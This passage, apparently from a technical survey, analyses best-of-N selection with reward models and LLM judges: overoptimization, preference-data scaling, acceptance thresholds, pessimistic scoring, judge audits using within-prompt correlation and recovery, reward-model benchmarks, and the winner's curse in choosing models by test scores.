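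The paper reports score statistics for six reward models on three combinations of benchmark and generator, giving 18 cases. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Of the individual problems, 71% met both Gaussian conditions for a rise followed by a fall.

Accuracy over all problems was nevertheless still rising at N = 8,192 for each of the four reward models whose results they tabulate. With the most accurate of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192. One likely reason is that the crossover often lies beyond any practical N. With the reported averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH, the formula gives a crossover near N = 25,000 for the Skywork model. It gives about 4 for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model with which Yano and colleagues found overoptimization particularly often.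 Both calculations use the same set of answers, so the usable range of N depends on both the generator and the reward model, and a developer who replaces the reward model cannot assume that the old N still works.

In the subset of cases with overoptimization, by contrast, accuracy with the Skywork model fell from 16% at N = 32 to 5% at N = 8,192. Because these cases were grouped by whether overoptimization occurred, accuracy was bound to fall, so the subset indicates how severe the problem can be but not how common it is.

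Real scores are also often not Gaussian. When a smaller Skywork model scored answers by Pythia-12B, an old open model, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the sets of right answers and 23% of the sets of wrong ones. A skewed curve passed for 65% and 43%. The general theory also covers skewed and heavy-tailed scores, but the crossover formula does not, and a curve fitted to ordinary scores is least trustworthy in the far tail. The formula is better for explaining why a selector failed than for choosing N.

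### Overoptimization and the amount of preference data

Many tasks have no correct answer to check against, so quality has to be measured with a score. Paying people to rate enough selected outputs is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model instead of human raters. Their models are now of historical interest only, but later researchers have reused the design.

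The reference was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected the outputs with the highest proxy scores and scored them with the reference model. As N grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose at first and later fell.

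For best-of-N, they found that one curve fitted the gain in reference score over an ordinary output:

gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(KL divergence).

α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for one size from the results for others. They chose the curve after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, which makes the law more credible than one that only describes data already in hand.

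Under this law, the gain declines slowly past its peak because *d* grows so slowly with N. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best N is about 150. The gain is still 95% of its peak at N = 1,000 and reaches zero only at about 24 million candidates. The fall from 65% to 21% in the Gaussian example above is much steeper, but that example describes a single problem with an especially weak selector, while Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts. An average that declines slowly can still include some prompts on which selection does serious harm.

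Gao and colleagues also used their data to rule out the simplest explanation of overoptimization. Suppose that a proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, that both are normally distributed, and that the noise has nothing to do with the quality. Then the expected quality of an output rises with its score by the fraction

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any gain in score is real. The winner is worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so choosing from more candidates never reduces expected quality. Since the observed quality did fall, the noise must have had some other distribution, or the proxies must have had errors of another kind. One possibility is that scores vary more for wrong answers than for right ones, which is why accuracy falls in the tail contest.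 Noise of the same size for every answer would not produce that fall.

More training data for the proxy gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which used much stronger models, proposes one. Its reference reward model had 70 billion parameters, and its proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of these responses. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded each proxy's largest gain in reference score at any N.

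They conclude that this peak gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The theory behind it is short. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. At best, then, the data allow a system to find the best of 2M responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like √(2 log 2M). The KL divergence K sets a separate limit of the same form. If σ is the standard deviation of true quality and *r* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, their result is

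gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2*r*M))).

The smaller of the two terms determines the limit, so more candidates can help only while K is the smaller. After that, only more comparisons can. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in step with log M. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so the largest useful N grows roughly in proportion to the preference data. The returns are small either way, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

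The evidence for this exact formula is mixed. With noiseless labels, √(log M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in peak gains. It fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies, but the two formulas were indistinguishable for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy (99.2% and 99.0%). Aouad and colleagues also added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, to imitate inconsistent raters. √(log M) then explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. Linear and square-root growth fitted much worse in every case, so the data strongly support diminishing returns but only weakly support one logarithmic formula over the other.

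In both studies the reference was another reward model. If the 70-billion-parameter model gives higher scores to superficial features that people also like, such as length, selecting with a proxy that rewards those features will appear to improve quality. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. They also chose the best N on the same 128 prompts they used to measure the gain, so the peaks are slightly too high. A developer without a reference score would have to choose N in advance and would usually miss the peak.

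### When every candidate is bad

When none of the candidates is acceptable, the top-score rule still selects the least bad one, and the scores usually don't reveal the problem. Developers mostly train reward models on comparisons between pairs of outputs, which indicate which output is better but not whether either is good enough. Adding 10 to all the scores for a prompt would leave every comparison unchanged, so a score of 3 may belong to an excellent answer on one prompt and a useless answer on another.

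In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) give the raters a third option, rejecting both outputs. They train the reward model so that a score of zero corresponds to this rejection and outputs with positive scores count as acceptable. But this threshold is too lenient when the system can choose from many outputs. Suppose a chatbot cannot answer a question, and the reward model mistakenly gives 2% of its bad answers a positive score. With one attempt, the system accepts a bad answer 2% of the time. With 32 attempts, it accepts one 48% of the time, because the top-score rule selects an answer with a positive score whenever one exists.

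Rho and Lee observed the effect in a small experiment. They trained a 270-million-parameter model to write positive film reviews and had it continue review openings from a public dataset. A separate sentiment classifier provided the reference labels. As N rose from 1 to 32, the number of unacceptable reviews that the reward model rated acceptable rose from 104 to 210, even though the average quality of the selected reviews improved. Some of this increase may have occurred because the system found a review to accept on more prompts. Even so, more bad reviews would reach users, and the average does not show this.

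Their remedy is to raise the threshold as N grows. They collect scores from prompts on which the generator almost never succeeds, and let *F*(*x*) be the share of these scores at or below *x*. The threshold τ for N candidates is the score at which

*F*(τ)^N = *F*(0).

With this threshold, N outputs for a hard prompt are no more likely to produce an acceptance than a single output was with a threshold of zero. In the chatbot example, the threshold for 32 attempts could let through only about one bad answer in 1,600, instead of one in 50. Rho and Lee generated the candidates in two batches of 16 and stopped after the first batch if its best candidate passed. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while average quality, on a scale from −1 to 1, dropped from 0.486 to 0.466.

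If no candidate passes, the system can decline to answer or hand the request to a person. The calculation assumes that the hard prompts used to set the threshold resemble those in deployment. If deployment prompts are harder, or lead to new kinds of bad output, the threshold may again be too low. The evidence comes from one tiny model on one task with an automatic grader, so it shows the mechanism more reliably than the size of the benefit elsewhere.

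### Tempering the top score

Raising a threshold doesn't change which candidate comes first. Other methods do, by giving less credit to scores that are likely to be wrong.

One of them is pessimistic scoring, which subtracts a penalty from each score according to how uncertain it is:

adjusted score = reward score − λ × uncertainty.

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates the uncertainty with a second network, trained on ordinary outputs from the generator to predict the reward model's internal representation of each output. The network is less accurate on outputs unlike its training examples, so a large prediction error marks an output on which the reward model may be unreliable. Training this network requires prompts but no labels.

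They tested the method on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers, and a reward model called OASST scored them. The penalty network was trained only on answers to GSM8K's training questions. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

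| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

With the reward score alone, more candidates eventually did harm on all three benchmarks. On BigBench-Hard they were ruinous, because at N = 512 the reward model almost always preferred a wrong answer. Combining score and penalty improved GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. (Yu and colleagues' text gives a gain of 15.5%, which matches a comparison of their method's best accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512.)

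The middle row shows that, on the two benchmarks the penalty network had not seen, choosing answers by typicality alone worked better than combining typicality with the reward score. The reward model made the selection worse, and the penalty helped mainly by overriding its scores. Some of the benefit may also have come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty demotes a long, wrong answer that ignores the required format and promotes a short, correct one that follows it. A simple format check might have achieved part of the improvement.

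Pessimism assumes that good answers look typical. This is reasonable for grade-school problems that the generator usually solves. On a hard problem where nearly all the generator's answers share the same mistake, the right answer is unusual, so a strong penalty will lower its rank. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats plain best-of-N in a simplified setting with a linear reward, but they describe the assumptions as "somewhat strong". On GSM8K, a range of fairly large penalties worked well. The other benchmarks needed larger ones, and a developer would need labelled examples to discover that.

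A second approach keeps the top-score rule but stops drawing candidates before wrong answers start to outscore right ones. Yano and colleagues use their crossover formula to decide when to stop. After at least 32 candidates, the system fits two overlapping normal curves to the prompt's scores so far. It needs no labels because it treats the curve with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the curve with the lower mean is also wider and the number of candidates has passed the estimated crossover, the system stops and submits the highest-scoring candidate so far.

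With a budget of 8,192 candidates per problem, the rule reduced the number of candidates by 21% to 32% for the four reward models in the supplementary results, while overall accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points. The rule is therefore mainly useful for saving computation with little loss of accuracy. In the subset of cases with overoptimization, it raised accuracy with the Skywork model from 4.9% to 8.6%. Always stopping at 32 candidates would have given 15.7%, so the rule usually stopped too late in these cases. However, that fixed limit would have lowered accuracy with Skywork by six percentage points over all problems.

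The stopping rule assumes that the higher-scoring group contains the right answers, which was false on 11% of problems. In most of those cases the higher group also had the wider spread of scores, so the rule did not stop and did no harm. On 1.4% of problems, it could have stopped just before right answers began to score highest. A more serious problem arises when none of the answers to a prompt are right. The rule will still fit two curves to the scores and label the higher-scoring group of wrong answers as right.

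*Majority of the Bests*, a 2025 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues, combines scores with voting. The system repeatedly draws a smaller random sample from the existing candidates and records the final answer of the highest-scoring candidate in each sample. It then submits the answer recorded most often. Suppose that, out of 100 candidates, one with a wrong answer gets the highest score by chance, and the next 30 by score all have the same right answer. Plain best-of-100 submits the wrong answer. With random samples of ten, that candidate appears in only about 10% of samples and wins those, while the right answer wins about 88%.

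The larger the samples, the more the scores count. The method is ordinary majority voting when each sample holds one candidate, and it becomes the top-score rule when samples are very large. It needs final answers that a program can match with one another, so it suits mathematics better than essays. It also protects only against isolated errors. If 30 candidates had made the same attractive mistake and one had been right, the mistake would have won about 88% of the samples, and the procedure would almost certainly have submitted it, even if the reward model had given the right answer the highest score.

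## How to test a reward model or judge used for selection

Developers usually test a reward model or judge by scoring a set of labelled answers and calculating one correlation between the scores and the reference labels. That correlation covers all the prompts at once, but a selector only ever compares candidates for the same prompt. Here is an invented case with two prompts and two answers to each:

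| | Reference label | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy prompt, answer B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard prompt, answer C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard prompt, answer D | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation over the four answers is 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse answer to each prompt. The correlation is high because the judge scores answers to the easy prompt higher, which doesn't help it choose between A and B.

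### Prompt averages and remainders

Each score can be split into the average score for its prompt and a remainder, and each label can be split the same way. The judge's average on the easy prompt is 0.85, so A has a remainder of −0.05 and B has +0.05. All candidates for a prompt share the same average, so only the remainders affect which one wins. The *within-prompt correlation* is the correlation between the score remainders and the label remainders, which is −1 in the example.

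The remainders for each prompt add up to zero, which makes them uncorrelated with the prompt averages. The overall correlation therefore has two separate parts:

overall *r* = √(*B*ₛ*B*ₗ) × *r*(between) + √(*W*ₛ*W*ₗ) × *r*(within).

*B*ₛ is the share of score variance that comes from differences between prompt averages, and *W*ₛ = 1 − *B*ₛ is the share from differences among candidates for the same prompt. *B*ₗ and *W*ₗ are the corresponding shares for the labels. When most of the variance lies between prompts, the within-prompt correlation hardly affects the overall correlation.

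### An audit of a judge on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both parts for a real judge. The test used four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Three answers came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100.

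GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many developers would accept, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula, ranking within prompts therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. If GPT-5 had ranked the candidates for each prompt at random, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

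Landesberg measures the usefulness of a selector by its *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieves:

recovery = (selected quality − random quality) / (best quality − random quality).

Suppose four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an expected quality of 0.7425, so perfect selection would add 0.1575. A judge that gives the first two candidates the same top score picks between them at random, which gives an expected quality of 0.80 and recovers 37% of that possible gain. A judge that ties all four has a recovery of zero, and one that picks the second has a recovery of −27%. For a whole test set, recovery is calculated from the average quality over all prompts under random selection, perfect selection and the judge's selection.

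On tasks with right and wrong answers, random quality is single-sample accuracy and best quality is coverage. For the four programming tasks in the first section, the unit tests' recovery was (50 − 45)/(75 − 45), or 17%.

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

In a simple case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose that scores and labels within each prompt are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and that both are measured in standard deviations from the prompt average. A candidate with score *s* then has an expected label of ρ*s*, so the winner's expected label is ρ times the expected maximum of N draws. Perfect selection would obtain the full maximum, so recovery is ρ for every N. This would give GPT-5 a recovery of 27%. Landesberg attributes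 its lower measured recovery to tied scores and departures from the normal model.

The audit also included five judges on a shared sample of about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
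| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation overstated how well every judge selects, but it ranked all five correctly by recovery. Within-prompt correlation explains why a selector is weak, but it ranked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini in the wrong order, so a developer who has the labels should also calculate recovery.

The reference labels limit what the audit can establish. They were scores between 0 and 1 that came with the dataset, and Landesberg did not rebuild them from human votes. If another language model influenced them, a judge related to that model would look better than it is. The candidates also came from several model configurations, whereas best-of-N normally draws them all from one. In a pilot with four fresh answers from one generator, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was only 2.2%, but the pilot had just 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2's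 scores as labels.

Results on mathematics avoid the doubt about labels because the answers are either right or wrong. On 512 problems with 32 candidates each, Landesberg found an overall correlation of 0.38, a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of about 30%. Only 30% of the variance in these labels lay between problems, which reduced how misleading the overall correlation could be.

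When answers are graded as right or wrong, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect scores give 1. A pooled AUC includes comparisons between answers to different tasks, while a within-task AUC compares only answers to the same task, as selection does. For a language-model verifier that scored patches for SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found a pooled AUC of 0.79 and a within-task AUC of 0.75. The pooled figure was higher because the verifier gave higher average scores to issues that the agent solved more often (correlation 0.59). Pooling exaggerated the verifier's advantage over chance by about a sixth, a much smaller distortion than in Landesberg's main test.

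### Tests that are too easy

Recovery can also mislead if the test candidates are unlike those in deployment. Landesberg's dataset included a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had written to be unhelpful. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. These gains came from avoiding an answer that the real generator would seldom produce, and GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the four serious answers.

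*Calibration*, which adjusts scores to match the labels on average, can also improve a test result without improving selection. If the adjustment always gives a higher output for a higher score, it can't change the candidates' ranking. Landesberg applied such an adjustment to all five judges. Their overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

### Ties and pairwise judging

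GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. When comparing two answers to the same prompt, it gave both the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference labels tied in 16%. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score for 99% of prompts, so the system had to pick among them at random.

The main problem was more likely that GPT-5 gave most reasonable answers to a prompt one of a few familiar scores than that the scale had only 20 levels. In a simulation by Landesberg, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Scoring each candidate five times and averaging reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two candidates when their scores were close achieved most of that gain with fewer scoring calls.

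Another remedy is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs:

| Best of 2, same pairs | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 had scored two answers equally but their labels differed, it almost always chose one when asked to compare them, and 78.5% of those choices were right. It could detect differences that its separate scores did not show. Both recovery figures are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs paired a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one.

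The improvement did not carry over to a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared all six pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% from comparisons and 79.8% from separate scores. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% on the main benchmark that the 40 prompts are a poor guide to its usual performance. Even so, a developer who plans to choose among four candidates should test pairwise judging with four.

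### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Many developers choose a reward model using a public benchmark instead of testing several themselves. Most of these benchmarks measure how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. Researchers have compared this accuracy with results in best-of-N and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF commonly uses the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm.

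In an early study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared reward models' benchmark accuracy with their best-of-N and PPO results. They trained ten reward models on preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the reference while the other nine acted as imperfect selectors. For best-of-N, their measure of success is the same as recovery. Accuracy had a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match, of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. Reward models with similar accuracy could still perform quite differently.

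Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt correlated at between 0.24 and 0.34. Matching the subject did not help in this way for PPO. Testing on the generator's own answers did not consistently predict results better than testing on answers from other models. All ten reward models came from the same base model and differed mainly in label noise, so this last result may not extend to reward models with more varied faults.

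In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models, a much larger and more varied set. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most items, the reward model must find one good answer among four, so random scoring gets 25%. They also used each model to choose among 16 answers from the generator Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores in the two settings had a correlation of 0.87. Because the models ranged from weak to strong, the benchmark is good for excluding poor selectors but less reliable for identifying the better of two close competitors.

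PPO gave a different result when Malik and colleagues used it to train the same generator with 17 of the reward models. Very low benchmark scores gave some warning of poor results, but among reward models that suited the training setup, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good generators.

Suitability depended mostly on *lineage*, the sequence of models from which a model descends. Developers build a reward model by further training an existing language model. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but different developers trained them further in different ways. Reward models built from the Instruct version often failed to improve the Tulu generator, even when they were among the best on the benchmark. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers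 who plan to use RLHF to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

The difference between selection and training comes partly from how each uses the scores. Best-of-16 leaves the generator unchanged and, as the previous section showed, can make an output at most 16 times as common. PPO changes the generator repeatedly, and the reward model scores outputs from the changed version. After many updates, these may be outputs that the original generator almost never produced, so the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on them. A reward model that shares the generator's lineage might score such outputs more reliably, which would explain the lineage effect, but Malik and colleagues did not test this.

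Selection depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. If two reward models rank every set of candidates identically, but one gives scores a hundred times as far apart, they select the same answers and get the same benchmark accuracy. In PPO, they could give the generator very different incentives, especially if training also penalizes it for moving away from its starting point.

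A benchmark can sometimes predict how well reward models work in both best-of-N selection and RLHF. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions about ten cultures, each in the appropriate language. Its scores tracked best-of-16 results for 20 reward models on separate tests of cultural knowledge. They also explained more than 60% of the variation in results after RLHF with 17 reward models, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark of general ability, explained less than 10%. So a benchmark may fail to predict training results partly because it tests the wrong subject.

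*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides much weaker evidence. The benchmark tests whether a reward model prefers answers that suit a particular user over answers that are good in general but ignore the user's stated needs. Ma and colleagues compared its ranking of six reward models with the models' results in best-of-16 and PPO. The Spearman correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than for two older personalized benchmarks. With only six models, however, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.45, so these results give little support to the paper's claim that the benchmark is a faithful predictor. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes the six accuracies fairly precise, but the comparison still includes only six models.

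### Predicting the gain from the generator's answers

The benefit of selection also depends on the generator. If the generator always gives the same answer to a prompt, even a perfect selector can't improve accuracy on it. Zhang and Li (2026) tried to predict the gain from best-of-64 before running the reward model on every candidate, in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*. They defined the gain as selected accuracy minus single-sample accuracy.

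They used 40 model configurations for mathematics and 16 for programming, built from three families of small models with six training methods. Each configuration answered 200 labelled prompts 64 times at each of three temperatures, which control how random the answers are. A linear regression then predicted the gain from four statistics:

- how much the share of samples giving the most common answer varies from prompt to prompt;
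- how widely the answers to a typical prompt are spread;
- how much the lengths of the answers vary;
- how many samples it typically takes to reach the first right answer.

Only the last of these requires labels. The predicted and measured gains had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.94 when Zhang and Li held out each training method in turn, and 0.85 when they used the predictor, without refitting it, for gains from a second reward model. An earlier version with 18 statistics failed in two tests. Its correlation was near zero for gains from majority voting, and negative when the regression was fitted only on mathematics and then used to rank the programming configurations.

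The method could help a developer decide which generators to test fully. It cannot test the reward model, because none of the four statistics uses its scores. For a given generator, the fitted predictor would predict the same gain whether the reward model was excellent or useless.

### Estimating selected accuracy from labelled candidates

After scoring and labelling M candidates for a prompt, a developer can estimate the selected accuracy for a smaller N by repeatedly drawing N of them at random, as Yano and colleagues did. A formula gives the exact average over all possible draws.

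Number the candidates from 1 for the lowest score to M for the highest. Candidate *i* wins a draw if the draw includes it and the other N − 1 candidates all come from the *i* − 1 below it. There are C(*i* − 1, N − 1) such draws out of C(M, N), so

estimated selected accuracy = sum over *i* of [C(*i* − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)] × *y*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if candidate *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The same formula works for quality ratings. If the M candidates are independent draws from the generator, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average. Wen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator for their best-of-N curves too.

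Take five candidates that are, from the lowest score to the highest, wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. The table gives each candidate's probability of winning:

| N | Lowest (wrong) | 2nd (wrong) | 3rd (right) | 4th (right) | Highest (wrong) | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
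| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Five labels give the whole curve, which rises and then falls. But the last row, N = 5, depends on a single label, so one prompt is weak evidence about it. A developer would average the estimates over many prompts.

Candidates with the same score should each receive the average of their weights, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. For judges that use only a few scores, Iyengar gives a version based on score levels. Let *R*(*b*) be the share of all candidates that score at level *b* or below. The winner comes from level *b* with probability *R*(*b*)^N − *R*(*b* − 1)^N. Multiplying this by the share of candidates at that level that are right, and summing over all levels, gives the probability that the winner is right.

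Suppose a judge gives its top score to 10% of candidates, and 60% of those are correct. The selected candidate has the top score 81% of the time with N = 16 and 99.9% of the time with N = 64. Selected accuracy therefore approaches 60% as N grows, regardless of how accurate the lower-scored candidates are. To decide whether a larger N is worthwhile, the developer mainly needs an accurate estimate of the share of top-scored candidates that are correct.

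### How little ordinary samples reveal about winners

As N grows, the estimate depends on fewer of the labels. For m ordinary draws on one prompt, this loss of information can be calculated from the weight formula in the previous section. A candidate that outscores a share *u* of the generator's outputs has a weight of N*u*^(N − 1) in best-of-N.

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. The standard formula is

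(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The average weight is 1, so the m weights add up to about m. The average squared weight is the integral of N²*u*^(2N − 2) from 0 to 1, which is N²/(2N − 1). The squared weights therefore add up to about mN²/(2N − 1), and

effective sample size ≈ m² / [mN²/(2N − 1)] = m(2N − 1)/N².

The table applies this to 1,000 labelled draws and gives the standard error if half the winners are right.

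| N | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 438 | 2.4 points |
| 16 | 121 | 4.5 points |
| 64 | 31 | 9.0 points |
| 256 | 8 | 18 points |

For large N, using every possible group of N from m draws gives an effective sample size of about 2m/N. With 1,000 draws and groups of 64, that is about 31, roughly double the 15 winners obtained by dividing the draws into separate groups.

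The formula is an approximation that treats labels as equally variable at every score. It also overstates the effective sample size when m is close to N. When m = N, only the top candidate's label counts, so the effective sample size is 1, but the formula gives nearly 2. Labelling 64 candidates for a single prompt is therefore unlikely to give a useful estimate of selected accuracy at N = 64.

### What to label

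Scoring a candidate is usually much cheaper than having a person label it. A developer can therefore measure one selector by generating and scoring many candidates but labeling only the winners. At N = 64, labels on 31 separate winners are about as informative as labels on 1,000 ordinary draws. The 31 winners can also come from 31 different prompts instead of one.

A developer can test several values of N with the same candidates by generating 64 for each prompt and finding the winner among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. Each time the group quadruples, the winner has a three-quarters chance of being a newly added candidate, which needs a label. The four winners therefore require an average of 1 + 3 × 0.75 = 3.25 labels per prompt, instead of 64. With 300 prompts, about 975 labels would give the accuracy at each N with a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points. The result for N = 1 is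 single-sample accuracy, so the developer can compare the four results to see whether selection helps and whether accuracy starts to fall as N grows.

Labels on winners are less useful for comparing selectors, because a different reward model would often choose different candidates. It is better to label every candidate on a smaller set of prompts, so the developer can test any number of selectors on the same labels. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of labelled answers, having more answers per prompt generally predicted a reward model's best-of-N performance better than having more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

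If every candidate is labeled, the developer can also see why selected accuracy is low. If coverage is low too, the developer needs a better generator, or more attempts if those produce correct answers. If coverage is high but recovery is low, the problem is the selector. Within-prompt correlation and the number of ties then indicate whether the selector can't tell correct candidates from incorrect ones or merely gives them the same score.

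In either design, the candidates should come from the generator the system will use, with the same prompt and settings, because selected accuracy depends on that generator's particular mistakes. If the generator changes, selected accuracy needs measuring again. Raters should get the answers in random order, without seeing the scores or knowing which answer won. They also need enough time to check each answer properly. When a wrong answer wins, it is often because it looks right, and a hurried rater may make the same mistake as the selector.

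## Choosing among whole models by a test

Developers also apply best-of-N selection to whole systems. They train several variants of a model, save *checkpoints* (copies made at different points in training), or try different prompts and settings. They give every variant the same test and keep the one with the highest score. Unlike a reward model, the test may have a perfect answer key, and each score is then a fair estimate of that variant's accuracy. The winner's score still overestimates its accuracy on average, because a variant is more likely to win if luck raised its score.

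### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer tests 20 variants on 500 questions, and each variant's true accuracy on such questions is 70%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above 70%. The top-scoring variant's expected score is therefore 70 + 1.87 × 2.05 = 73.8%, but it will get only about 70% of new questions right.

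This is the *winner's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that it affects any decision made by ranking options by estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate.

The developer in the example loses nothing by choosing the top variant, since all 20 are equally good. The harm comes from treating its test score of 73.8% as its true accuracy. If the model already in use has a true accuracy of 72%, switching will appear to raise accuracy by nearly two points but will actually lower it by two.

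When the options differ in quality, the best one often wins on merit and needs less luck. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The gaps and overstatements are in standard errors:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected overstatement | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
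| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

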